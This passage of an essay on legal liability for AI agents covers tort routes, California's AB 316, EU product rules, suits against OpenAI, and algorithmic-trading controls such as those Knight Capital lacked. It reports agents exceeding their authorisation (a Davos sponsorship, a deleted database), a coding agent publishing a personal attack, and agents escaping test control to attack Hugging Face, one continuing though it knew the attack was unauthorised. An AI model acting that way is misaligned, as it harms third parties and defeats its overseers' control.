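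Naming a governing law in the contract does not necessarily settle which law decides whether an agent had authority to make it. The EU's main regulation on the law governing contracts does not cover whether an agent can bind its principal to a third party. If two firms' agents choose Singapore law for a sale, a European court might still use another country's law to decide whether an agent had authority to bind its firm. The UN convention on international sales of goods, which applies automatically to many cross-border deals between businesses, leaves both authority and mistake to national law.

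Clear notice of the agent's limits would help the firm under most of these laws. Its software could begin every negotiation with a signed message stating that the agent may buy only 230-volt, returnable pumps, and refuse to order until the seller's agent has signed a receipt for that message. The seller would then find it hard to claim it believed the agent was authorized to buy anything else.

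## Who pays when an agent harms someone

Suppose the firm refuses the 120-volt pumps and tells its agent to find replacements by Monday. The agent and its sub-agents start checking prices and stock at a small supplier's online shop. When the shop responds slowly, the agents resend their requests, and by 9 a.m. it is receiving thousands of requests a minute. The shop crashes and stays offline until the evening, and the supplier loses $12,000 in profit.

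This supplier never made a deal with the firm, so the rules on contracts and authority do not help it. It has to rely on tort law, which determines when someone must compensate a stranger for harm. It also has to find out whose agents caused the harm. A stock exchange would already know, but the supplier has only a list of network addresses, which may lead to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. Getting a customer's name from that company could require a court order.

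Once the supplier has a name, there are four main ways to claim:

| Route | Whom the supplier would sue | What it must prove | Why an agent makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm, the provider or the sub-agents' operator | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and a loss that this caused | Nobody may have foreseen what the agent did, and the defendants hold the logs |
| Vicarious liability | The firm | Someone acting for the firm committed a wrong as part of the job | Software cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense |
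| Product liability | The provider | A defect in the product caused a type of harm that the rules cover | The agent's behaviour depends on the model, the firm's settings and the websites it reads |
| Strict liability | Whoever carried on an unusually dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm | Very little of what agents do counts as such an activity |

### What counts as carelessness

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, supervised it and responded to problems. The supplier's best evidence may be that the agent had no limit on requests per minute, nobody at the firm using it was watching it, and the supplier's 9:30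 email asking that firm to stop went unread until 4 p.m. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects the standard to rise as industry practice matures, so light supervision that seems reasonable today may seem careless in a few years.

A defendant usually has to pay only for harm it could have foreseen. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that foreseeability is hard to prove with agents, because a developer cannot predict a model's particular mistake and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose. Some scholars reply that courts should describe the harm more generally. The choice of description could decide the case of the crashed shop. Few people would have predicted that the sub-agents would respond to slow replies by repeating every question. But a program that requests pages without any limit can obviously overload a small website, and web crawlers were doing so long before language models.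 Yao accepts that a general description can establish a duty of care, but not that it can show how to divide the blame between the user, the developer and anyone else involved.

The supplier must also show that the agents caused the crash. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares uncertainty about causation in such cases to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose the shop was holding a sale that day and had only a 40% chance of staying online without the agents. Under the ordinary rule, the supplier would get nothing, because the shop would probably have crashed anyway. A court that compensated lost chances would award 40% of the loss, or $4,800. Herbosch concludes from parallels like this that tort law needs to be refined for AI rather than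 overhauled.

The supplier's biggest obstacle is that American and English courts usually refuse to compensate for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property, whether or not AI is involved. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost customers when a large gas leak near Los Angeles forced residents from their homes. The supplier could reply that the agents contacted its server directly, while the gas company had no dealings with those businesses. The supplier may do better with an older claim called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's belongings, since California courts allow it when electronic messages impair a computer.

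### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars the firm from defending itself by saying that the agent flooded the shop on its own initiative. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm, so it also covers the provider and the sub-agents' operator. Labour unions supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

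The statute (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*) lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under it, the firm can't argue that the agent decided for itself to send the requests, but it can argue that no reasonable buyer would expect a price check to crash a shop. The two arguments rest on much the same facts, and judges will have to distinguish them.

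Yao describes a case in which a software maintainer reported, in February 2026, that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, reply to people and write blog posts, with few instructions and no review before publication. In a California lawsuit, AB 316 would stop the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy. The operator could still argue that nobody expects a bug-fixing program to attack a person's reputation, though that argument is less convincing if the operator let the program publish blog posts.

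AB 316 does not give the supplier a new claim or divide the cost among the defendants. The defendants can also argue that the supplier was partly at fault, such as by not limiting how many requests one visitor can make, which is a common and cheap setting for an online shop. If a court put 25% of the blame on the supplier, a $12,000 award would fall to $9,000.

### Treating the agent like an employee

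If one of the firm's employees had carelessly crashed the shop with a script, the supplier could claim from the firm by proving only that the employee was careless and was doing the firm's work. It would not have to show that the managers had done anything wrong. The employee's carelessness counts as a wrong because she owes other people a duty of care, but an agent owes nobody a duty, so on a strict reading there is no wrong for which the firm is liable. A court could avoid this result by considering whether a human buyer who sent the same requests would have been careless. If it treats the agent as a tool instead, the supplier would have to prove that the firm itself was negligent.

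Employers are generally not liable when an employee abandons the job to do something unrelated, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao proposes applying this rule to agents, using their logs to find where they departed from what the user authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Finding meetings was part of its task, but nobody had asked him to approve the sponsorship.

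The pump agent did not stray like this. The firm told it to find pumps, and sending too many requests looks like doing that job badly, which employers are usually liable for. In California, AB 316 might also block the frolic argument, since claiming that the agent abandoned its task is close to claiming that it acted autonomously.

The firm has a better argument if another company ran the sub-agents. Businesses are usually not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, so the firm could argue that the supplier should sue that company. Vendors can sometimes be directly liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks the case may show that an AI vendor, as well as its customer,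 can be liable under agency law.

### Claims against the provider

A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. The supplier would probably argue that the agent's design was defective because it had no built-in limit on requests. In many US states, the supplier would have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is easy here. The provider might reply that its product came with a limit and the firm switched it off.

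Product liability law developed for physical goods, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Florida's attorney general is now bringing similar claims against OpenAI. The state's June 1 complaint has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Both cases concern chatbots, but the rulings could also affect claims over agents.

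Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A manufacturer is liable for such a defect however careful it was, whereas liability for a design defect usually depends on what was reasonable. The supplier would still have to show that poor data caused the flood. Even then, its loss would be purely financial, and American product liability generally does not cover such losses.

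### The EU's new product rules

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software subject to product liability. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, although a substantial software update can count as a new product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

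The directive would not help the supplier. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover lost sales alone, so even a sole trader would get nothing for the day offline.

Suppose, though, that the crash also destroyed family photos that the supplier's owner kept on the same server. She could claim for this loss from the agent's provider, and the directive would make her case easier to prove:

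- If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

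The provider can rebut each presumption. These rules do not apply to a firm that only used the agent, unless it substantially modified the software outside the provider's control. The directive therefore mainly helps private individuals with a claim against a provider, and does not help a business that loses money because of another business's agent.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the supplier because it covered fault-based claims, including those by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Governments and the European Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. The supplier's claim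 now depends on national law. French courts, for example, are generally more willing than German ones to compensate purely financial losses.

### Liability without fault

A company that blasts rock with explosives usually has to pay for any damage, however careful it was. Under this rule, the purest form of strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. But American courts reserve it for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Checking pump prices meets neither condition, so the rule would not apply.

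Training and testing agents that are skilled at hacking is a better candidate for this kind of liability. Such agents can do serious damage if they escape, few companies work on them, and the people at risk have no say in the tests. Some scholars have proposed extending the liability to AI, but doing so without a statute would be a large step for a court.

### What US authorities are doing

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go out of control. This is a problem for the White House's approach, because lawsuits can replace regulation only if victims can win them. Among the bills Congress is drafting, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require many consumer agents to keep records of their actions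 and to work within limits that users can revoke, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such records could help a victim find the right defendant.

The president's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with deliberate misuse. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, and it specifically mentions using agents to take data. It relies on existing criminal laws and creates no right that the supplier could enforce in court.

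One of those laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but its offences generally require a person to have intended the access or the damage. The firm intended only to get prices. Zweifel-Keegan likewise notes in *A view from DC* that hacking laws may cover less than consumer protection law when an agent acts on its own.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a firmer line. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objecting on September 25 to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies claimed an AI system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, which he suggested could cover AI developers that fail to disclose data breaches.

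Audit trails do not always show that. The coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database broke explicit written rules, as Brinsa points out, although it stayed within the access its credential gave it. Ferguson's conclusion can still hold, because people chose the agent and created the credential. But his remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would not hold providers liable for everything. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025.

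Even if Ferguson gets his way, the supplier can't sue under the FTC's main statute, because only the agency can enforce it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet tested his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the attack as an ordinary failure of care, calling it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says OpenAI admitted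 to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta could struggle to show that OpenAI should have foreseen this particular attack, but 80 earlier incidents could make the general risk hard to deny, depending on their dates. Companies that investigate and record their agents' failures create such evidence against themselves, which gives them a reason to look less closely. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that incentive.

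The state is relying on two laws outside the supplier's four routes. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation could make the penalty enormous. The suit does not ask for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

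OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Bonta repeated his main accusations in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling.

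Four nonprofits brought a broader case that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents caused many incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are seeking an injunction, so this case would not compensate victims either.

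### Why a firm with little to lose takes less care

Liability is meant to compensate people who are harmed. The prospect of paying should also make firms prevent harm, but this works only if they have enough money to pay.

Suppose a firm's agent has a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and a $30,000 precaution would cut the chance to 5%. On average, the precaution prevents $50,000 of harm, so it is worth taking. Now compare a firm that can pay the full $1,000,000 with one that has only $200,000 to lose. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, regardless of fault, the figures look like this:

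| | Firm that can pay in full | Firm with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | 10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | 10% × $200,000 = $20,000 |
| Expected payment with the precaution | 5% × $1,000,000 = $50,000 | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 |
| Saving | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Net result | Gains $20,000 | Loses $20,000 |

The smaller firm therefore doesn't take the precaution. If the harm occurs, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims bear the other $800,000. The precaution pays for itself only if a firm has at least $600,000 to lose, since 5% of $600,000 is $30,000.

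A negligence rule does somewhat better. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. This precaution costs $30,000 and prevents an average of $50,000 of harm, so a firm that takes it owes nothing even if the harm occurs. Taking the precaution now saves the firm its whole expected payment, which is 10% of its assets, so the break-even point falls to $300,000. The firm with $200,000 still saves only $20,000 and skips the precaution. The rule also works only if victims can prove that a firm skipped the precaution, which is again difficult when logs are missing.

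This matters for small deployers because, with agents, the harm a firm can do no longer depends on its size. A three-person business could once annoy a supplier with perhaps a hundred phone calls a day, but with an agent it can send as many requests as a multinational. A large company can also put its agent in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A small firm may still be careful in order to protect its own data and reputation, but that does little to protect a stranger's online shop.

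Compulsory insurance or a deposit could restore the missing incentive. Making the provider responsible is another solution. If the provider could build the precaution into its agent once for $30,000 and sell the agent to 1,000 firms, the precaution would cost $30 per firm, and even the smallest firm would gain from it.

### Proposals for dividing the cost

A popular principle is that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay. In the case of the crashed shop, the provider could have built in a request limit, the firm could have set one, or the supplier could have restricted its visitors. The supplier's fix might well have been the cheapest, so the principle could leave the supplier, who was the victim, with the whole loss. Bonta's complaint rejects this result, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe AI experiments. The principle also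 gives little guidance in advance, because a court can often identify the cheapest precaution only after an expensive trial.

Strict liability for deployers would be simpler, since the supplier would only have to show whose agent caused the crash. Deployers choose to use the agent and benefit from it, so arguably they should pay for the harm it causes. But many deployers can't inspect or change the model, and the smallest may not be able to pay.

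Providers usually have more money and can fix a fault for every customer at once, but they don't control how customers use their agents. Under strict liability, a provider would pay when a firm connected a sound agent to the wrong system, and careful customers would cover the cost of careless ones through higher prices. Very broad liability could also discourage uses that mostly benefit other people, which Herbosch considers one of the few distinctive problems AI raises. A reasonable compromise would be to make providers strictly liable for missing or broken controls that only they can supply, and deployers liable for careless settings and supervision.

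Joint liability would let the supplier recover its full loss from any one of the companies responsible. Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault on the sub-agents' operator, 30% on the firm and 10% on the provider, and the operator is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the supplier gets $4,800 of its $12,000. Under joint liability it gets the full amount, and whichever company pays can try to recover the others' shares. California already has joint liability for financial losses, though the supplier would still have to establish a claim. This is clearly unfair to a provider with 10% of the fault, which may have to pay all the damages. Providers might respond by refusing small customers or requiring them to cover any losses, though that promise is worth little if the customer is bankrupt.

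Other proposals focus on the agent itself. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, want developers to build agents for high-stakes uses that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve their principals. The proposal would impose legal duties directly on agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. These duties could also support vicarious liability, because an agent that breached one would have committed a wrong for which its deployer could be held liable.

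Agents probably would not obey the law reliably, even if they had a duty to. At least one agent in the Hugging Face attack recognised that the attack was unauthorised but continued. Many laws are also too vague for an agent to apply with confidence. For example, sending a shop a million requests may be unlawful while sending a hundred is harmless, but no statute sets the limit. A duty to obey the law could prevent some harm, but an agent with no money still couldn't compensate anyone.

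Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could hold money and other property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate, so a victim could trace them to the A-corp and its owners. Because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect those running an A-corp to avoid harm for which it would have to pay damages. Owners could still be liable when they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

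The main weakness of this proposal is that an A-corp may also lack the assets to pay victims. An owner could put an agent into an A-corp with $20,000, and the $30,000 precaution would then save the A-corp only $1,000. Victims could be worse off if the A-corp shielded an owner who would otherwise have to pay in full. To prevent this, the law would have to require each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could do. Somebody would have to estimate that harm before the agent started work.

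## Automated trading on regulated exchanges

Stock exchanges already make firms hold money to cover harm their software could cause. Brokers have sent orders to exchanges electronically since the 1970s, and their programs now trade with strangers' programs in millionths of a second. The EU securities regulator's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Most of these algorithms are not language-model agents, but like those agents, they can commit a principal to a deal before anyone has looked at it.

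### One order, from client to exchange

Suppose the pump firm has $38,000 to spare and lets a treasury agent invest it. The agent orders 1,000 shares of a large company at no more than $38 each.

| Step | What happens | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent sends the order to the firm's broker | The firm, which must pay for what its account buys |
| Risk checks | The broker's software checks the account, the firm's credit, and the order's price and size | The broker, to its regulator |
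| Routing | The broker's router splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges | The broker, whose identifier is on every child order |
| Matching | An exchange pairs each child order with a seller's order | The exchange, for applying its published rules |
| Clearing | A clearing house steps in between buyer and seller, and shares and money change hands the next business day | The broker, if the firm does not pay; the clearing house, if the broker fails |

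A member of the exchange is responsible for every order, so a seller of shares never has to read a mandate or find out whether the buyer used an agent.

### Limits under the broker's own control

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which made the broker's checks compulsory. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to these arrangements too.

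Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls designed to block orders that:

- would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- fall outside sensible price or size limits, or look like duplicates;
- involve a security that the customer may not trade.

The broker must also allow access only to people and accounts it has approved. It must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit or switch off the check. The broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the other checks, but the broker providing access remains responsible for them, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

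The limits apply to a customer's total, so agents cannot promise the same money several times, as the sub-agent could with its $500 for deposits. Suppose the pump firm has a $100,000 limit with its broker, and three of its agents each order $40,000 of shares. All three orders go through the broker's software, which accepts two and rejects the third because it would bring the total to $120,000. This works less well if the firm has accounts with several brokers, since each broker sees only the orders placed through it.

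These checks do not show whether the firm wanted the shares, so if the agent spends $38,000 on the wrong company, the order goes through.

### Testing and shutdown in the EU

The EU places similar duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, requires them to set limits, test and monitor their systems, and tell regulators that they trade this way. A firm may give clients direct access to an exchange only if it has proper controls, and it is responsible for ensuring that those clients follow the rules.

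The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires that, before a trading algorithm goes live, the firm test it away from its live systems and someone chosen by senior management approve it. The firm must also cap the number of securities and exchanges the algorithm can use, and the price, value and number of its orders.

Once the algorithm is trading, software must block orders with unusual prices or sizes and limit the number of messages the algorithm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must receive an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If the treasury agent has bought 600 of its 1,000 shares, this function cancels the order for the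 other 400 but does not reverse the purchase of the 600.

Every year, the firm assesses its own systems and writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. It also tests whether the systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This process does not include outside certification, so a firm can overlook the same weakness year after year.

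### Records that name the algorithm

A firm can cancel the right orders only if it knows where they came from. The delegated regulation therefore requires it to identify the algorithm behind each order, as well as the trader, trading desk or client responsible. The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, including who made the change and who approved it. An investigator can then trace an unusual order to an algorithm and find out who made and approved the latest change to it. Exchanges in the EU also keep codes for the algorithms in their own order records.

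Clients with direct access to an exchange sometimes pass it on to clients of their own. The firm providing the access must be able to tell these indirect clients' orders apart, but it does not have to know who the clients are. Sub-agents could carry codes that distinguish them in the same way, which would let a seller block one that misbehaves without learning whom it works for.

Investigators can put records from different firms in order only if the firms' clocks agree. If a broker's clock runs two seconds fast, an order may appear to leave the broker after the exchange executed it. US brokers must keep the clocks they use for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of NIST's official time. The EU requires high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time.

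The US combines these records in the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and the system links the reports into one history. The SEC proposed it within weeks of a sudden market crash in May 2010, which regulators took almost five months to explain. Firms must meet its requirements on reporting, accuracy and clock synchronisation, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* notes. Some reports are still incomplete, inaccurate or late, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. Even so, regulators have far more information than the pump firm, whose evidence is held by three companies.

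### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details a failure at Knight Capital, a broker that lacked the limits and handled about 10% of US share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller child orders. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the old code.

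In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

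When trading began, the eighth server sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million.

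Knight lacked two controls that would have limited the damage. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically stopped new orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen that showed positions but not limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

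Rule 15c3-5 already required an automatic capital limit. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight's case shows that a firm can complete much of the paperwork for a self-assessment and still miss a serious risk.

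Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Its trading loss was 38 times as large, so the loss was probably a much stronger lesson for other brokers than the penalty.

### Why Knight had to keep the trades

Knight's customers had ordered a certain number of shares, and anything beyond that number belonged to Knight. The orders carried Knight's identifier, so it could not claim that someone else had sent them. Knight could avoid most of the loss only if the exchanges cancelled the trades.

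US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which they identify mainly by comparing the trade's price with a reference, such as the last trade before the error. A member normally has 30 minutes to request a review. Under the rules in 2012, if an error affected 20 or more stocks, a trade generally had to be priced at least 30% away from the reference to be cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks Knight had traded.

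This was harsh on Knight but fair to the people it traded with, who had accepted prices that looked normal and might already have spent the money. A published threshold also avoids a dispute over what a programmer knew, as happened in the Quoine case. EU exchanges must also be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases.

Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with another firm the following year. If it had failed, the clearing house would have used Knight's deposits and, if necessary, money from other members to complete its trades. The clearing house guarantees only that trades are completed, so the guarantee did not help investors who paid more because Knight's orders had pushed prices up.

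### What regulators say about AI agents

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to special trading accounts. The connection uses MCP, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Robinhood (2026) tells customers that it does not supervise or audit these agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders the agents place.

A disclaimer may determine whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot remove a broker's duties under Rule 15c3-5. The rule makes no exception for orders from AI, so whichever broker sends the order to an exchange still has to check it. The checks mainly protect the broker and the market, so an agent could put a customer's retirement savings into one risky company without exceeding any limit.

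In June, House Democrats Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues sent the SEC a list of 13 questions about trading by AI agents. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, and when an agent's developer would have to register with the SEC. They requested answers by July 31, but two weeks after that date a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply.

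So far, US regulators have mostly said that existing rules apply. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, added a chapter on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 FINRA post, Ruppert warned that agents may exceed their intended authority and that their reasoning can be hard to trace, but the post created no new requirements. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The rule changes he outlined concern trading on blockchains, not AI agents.

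ESMA gave more specific advice in a February briefing, which is not binding. ESMA acknowledges that the EU's algorithmic trading rules do not specifically address AI, and that the AI Act does not currently classify AI trading as high-risk. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible and should be able to stop it without that company's consent. The trading rules still apply when an employee approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. Firms should also consider testing a model again after retraining it, and watch for small adjustments that add up to a large change.

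This advice is hard to follow when an agent runs on a provider's model, because the provider may change the model without telling the firm. The delegated regulation also calls for testing to ensure that an algorithm does not behave "in an unintended manner", but passing tests, however many, cannot prove this about a language model. It is probably safer to let the model choose trades and have simpler software enforce the limits.

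### Flash crashes

Despite these rules, markets still have flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes. In the US crash of May 6, 2010, one investor's program sold stock-market futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The US adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months later, and the EU also wanted its rules to contain such events, according to Citibank's *Algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2016).

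The EU rules had applied for more than four years when Nordic share prices crashed in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London, where nearly identical rules applied, meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion reached a trading algorithm. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

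Defenders of the rules can point out that only about 0.3% of the mistaken order was sold and that investigators knew whose order it was. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million. After the crash, ESMA reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but that the controls were not always robust. It now says that traders should not be able to override the main limits or get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. It also says that firms should check both the parent order and the running total of its child orders, checks that would also have caught Knight's error.

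This defends the rules well as a way to assign responsibility, but less well as a way to prevent crashes. A broker's limits can stop one absurd order, but not thousands of sensible-looking orders that all go the same way. Foster and Sherman worry that AI agents trained on similar data could cause such a rush. As a separate remedy, exchanges pause trading when a price moves too far too fast, but nobody can pause every agent ordering pumps on the open web.

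### What would work without an operator

Exchange controls rely on approved members, capital, standard products and shared records. An open network guarantees none of these, but a firm can still adopt the controls that apply to its own software. It can test an agent separately, start it with low limits, have a second person check each update, and keep an off switch outside the agent's reach. A message limit with an automatic shutdown would have kept the pump firm's agents from crashing the small supplier's shop. But nobody would check whether the firm had done any of this, and Knight made serious mistakes even with a regulator and a compliance department.

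Where agents depend on an outside provider, such as a payment company that keeps a running total of their spending, that provider could do some of the checking that a broker does.

Price checks and cancellations are harder to copy because they rely on standard products. One ordinary share in a company is the same as another, so an exchange can compare an order with the last trade. There may be no recent price for 200 pumps of a particular type, and even if there were, $190 each would not have looked suspicious. Cancelling a share trade within the hour is also easy because the shares have not yet changed hands, while pumps may already be on a lorry. The two firms could agree in advance that either may cancel within an hour if the order conflicts with a signed mandate, but they would need someone to settle disputes.

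A shared audit trail would not work, because no one could make every participant report to it. Algorithm codes and signed receipts would still help two willing firms match their logs.

The money behind each order is the hardest thing to replace. Knight needed capital and a clearing arrangement to trade, and it could not abandon its identifier when it lost money, but nothing on the open web imposes either condition.

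## Deposits, reputation and insurance on open networks

Suppose the seller had promised 230-volt pumps and knowingly shipped 120-volt ones. The firm sues and wins $38,000, but the seller is a foreign company with an empty bank account, and its owner has already opened another shop under a new name. The seller's agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay either.

A buyer who can't rely on a court when dealing with an unfamiliar seller can ask the seller for a deposit, check how earlier customers fared, or buy insurance.

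### Paying through escrow

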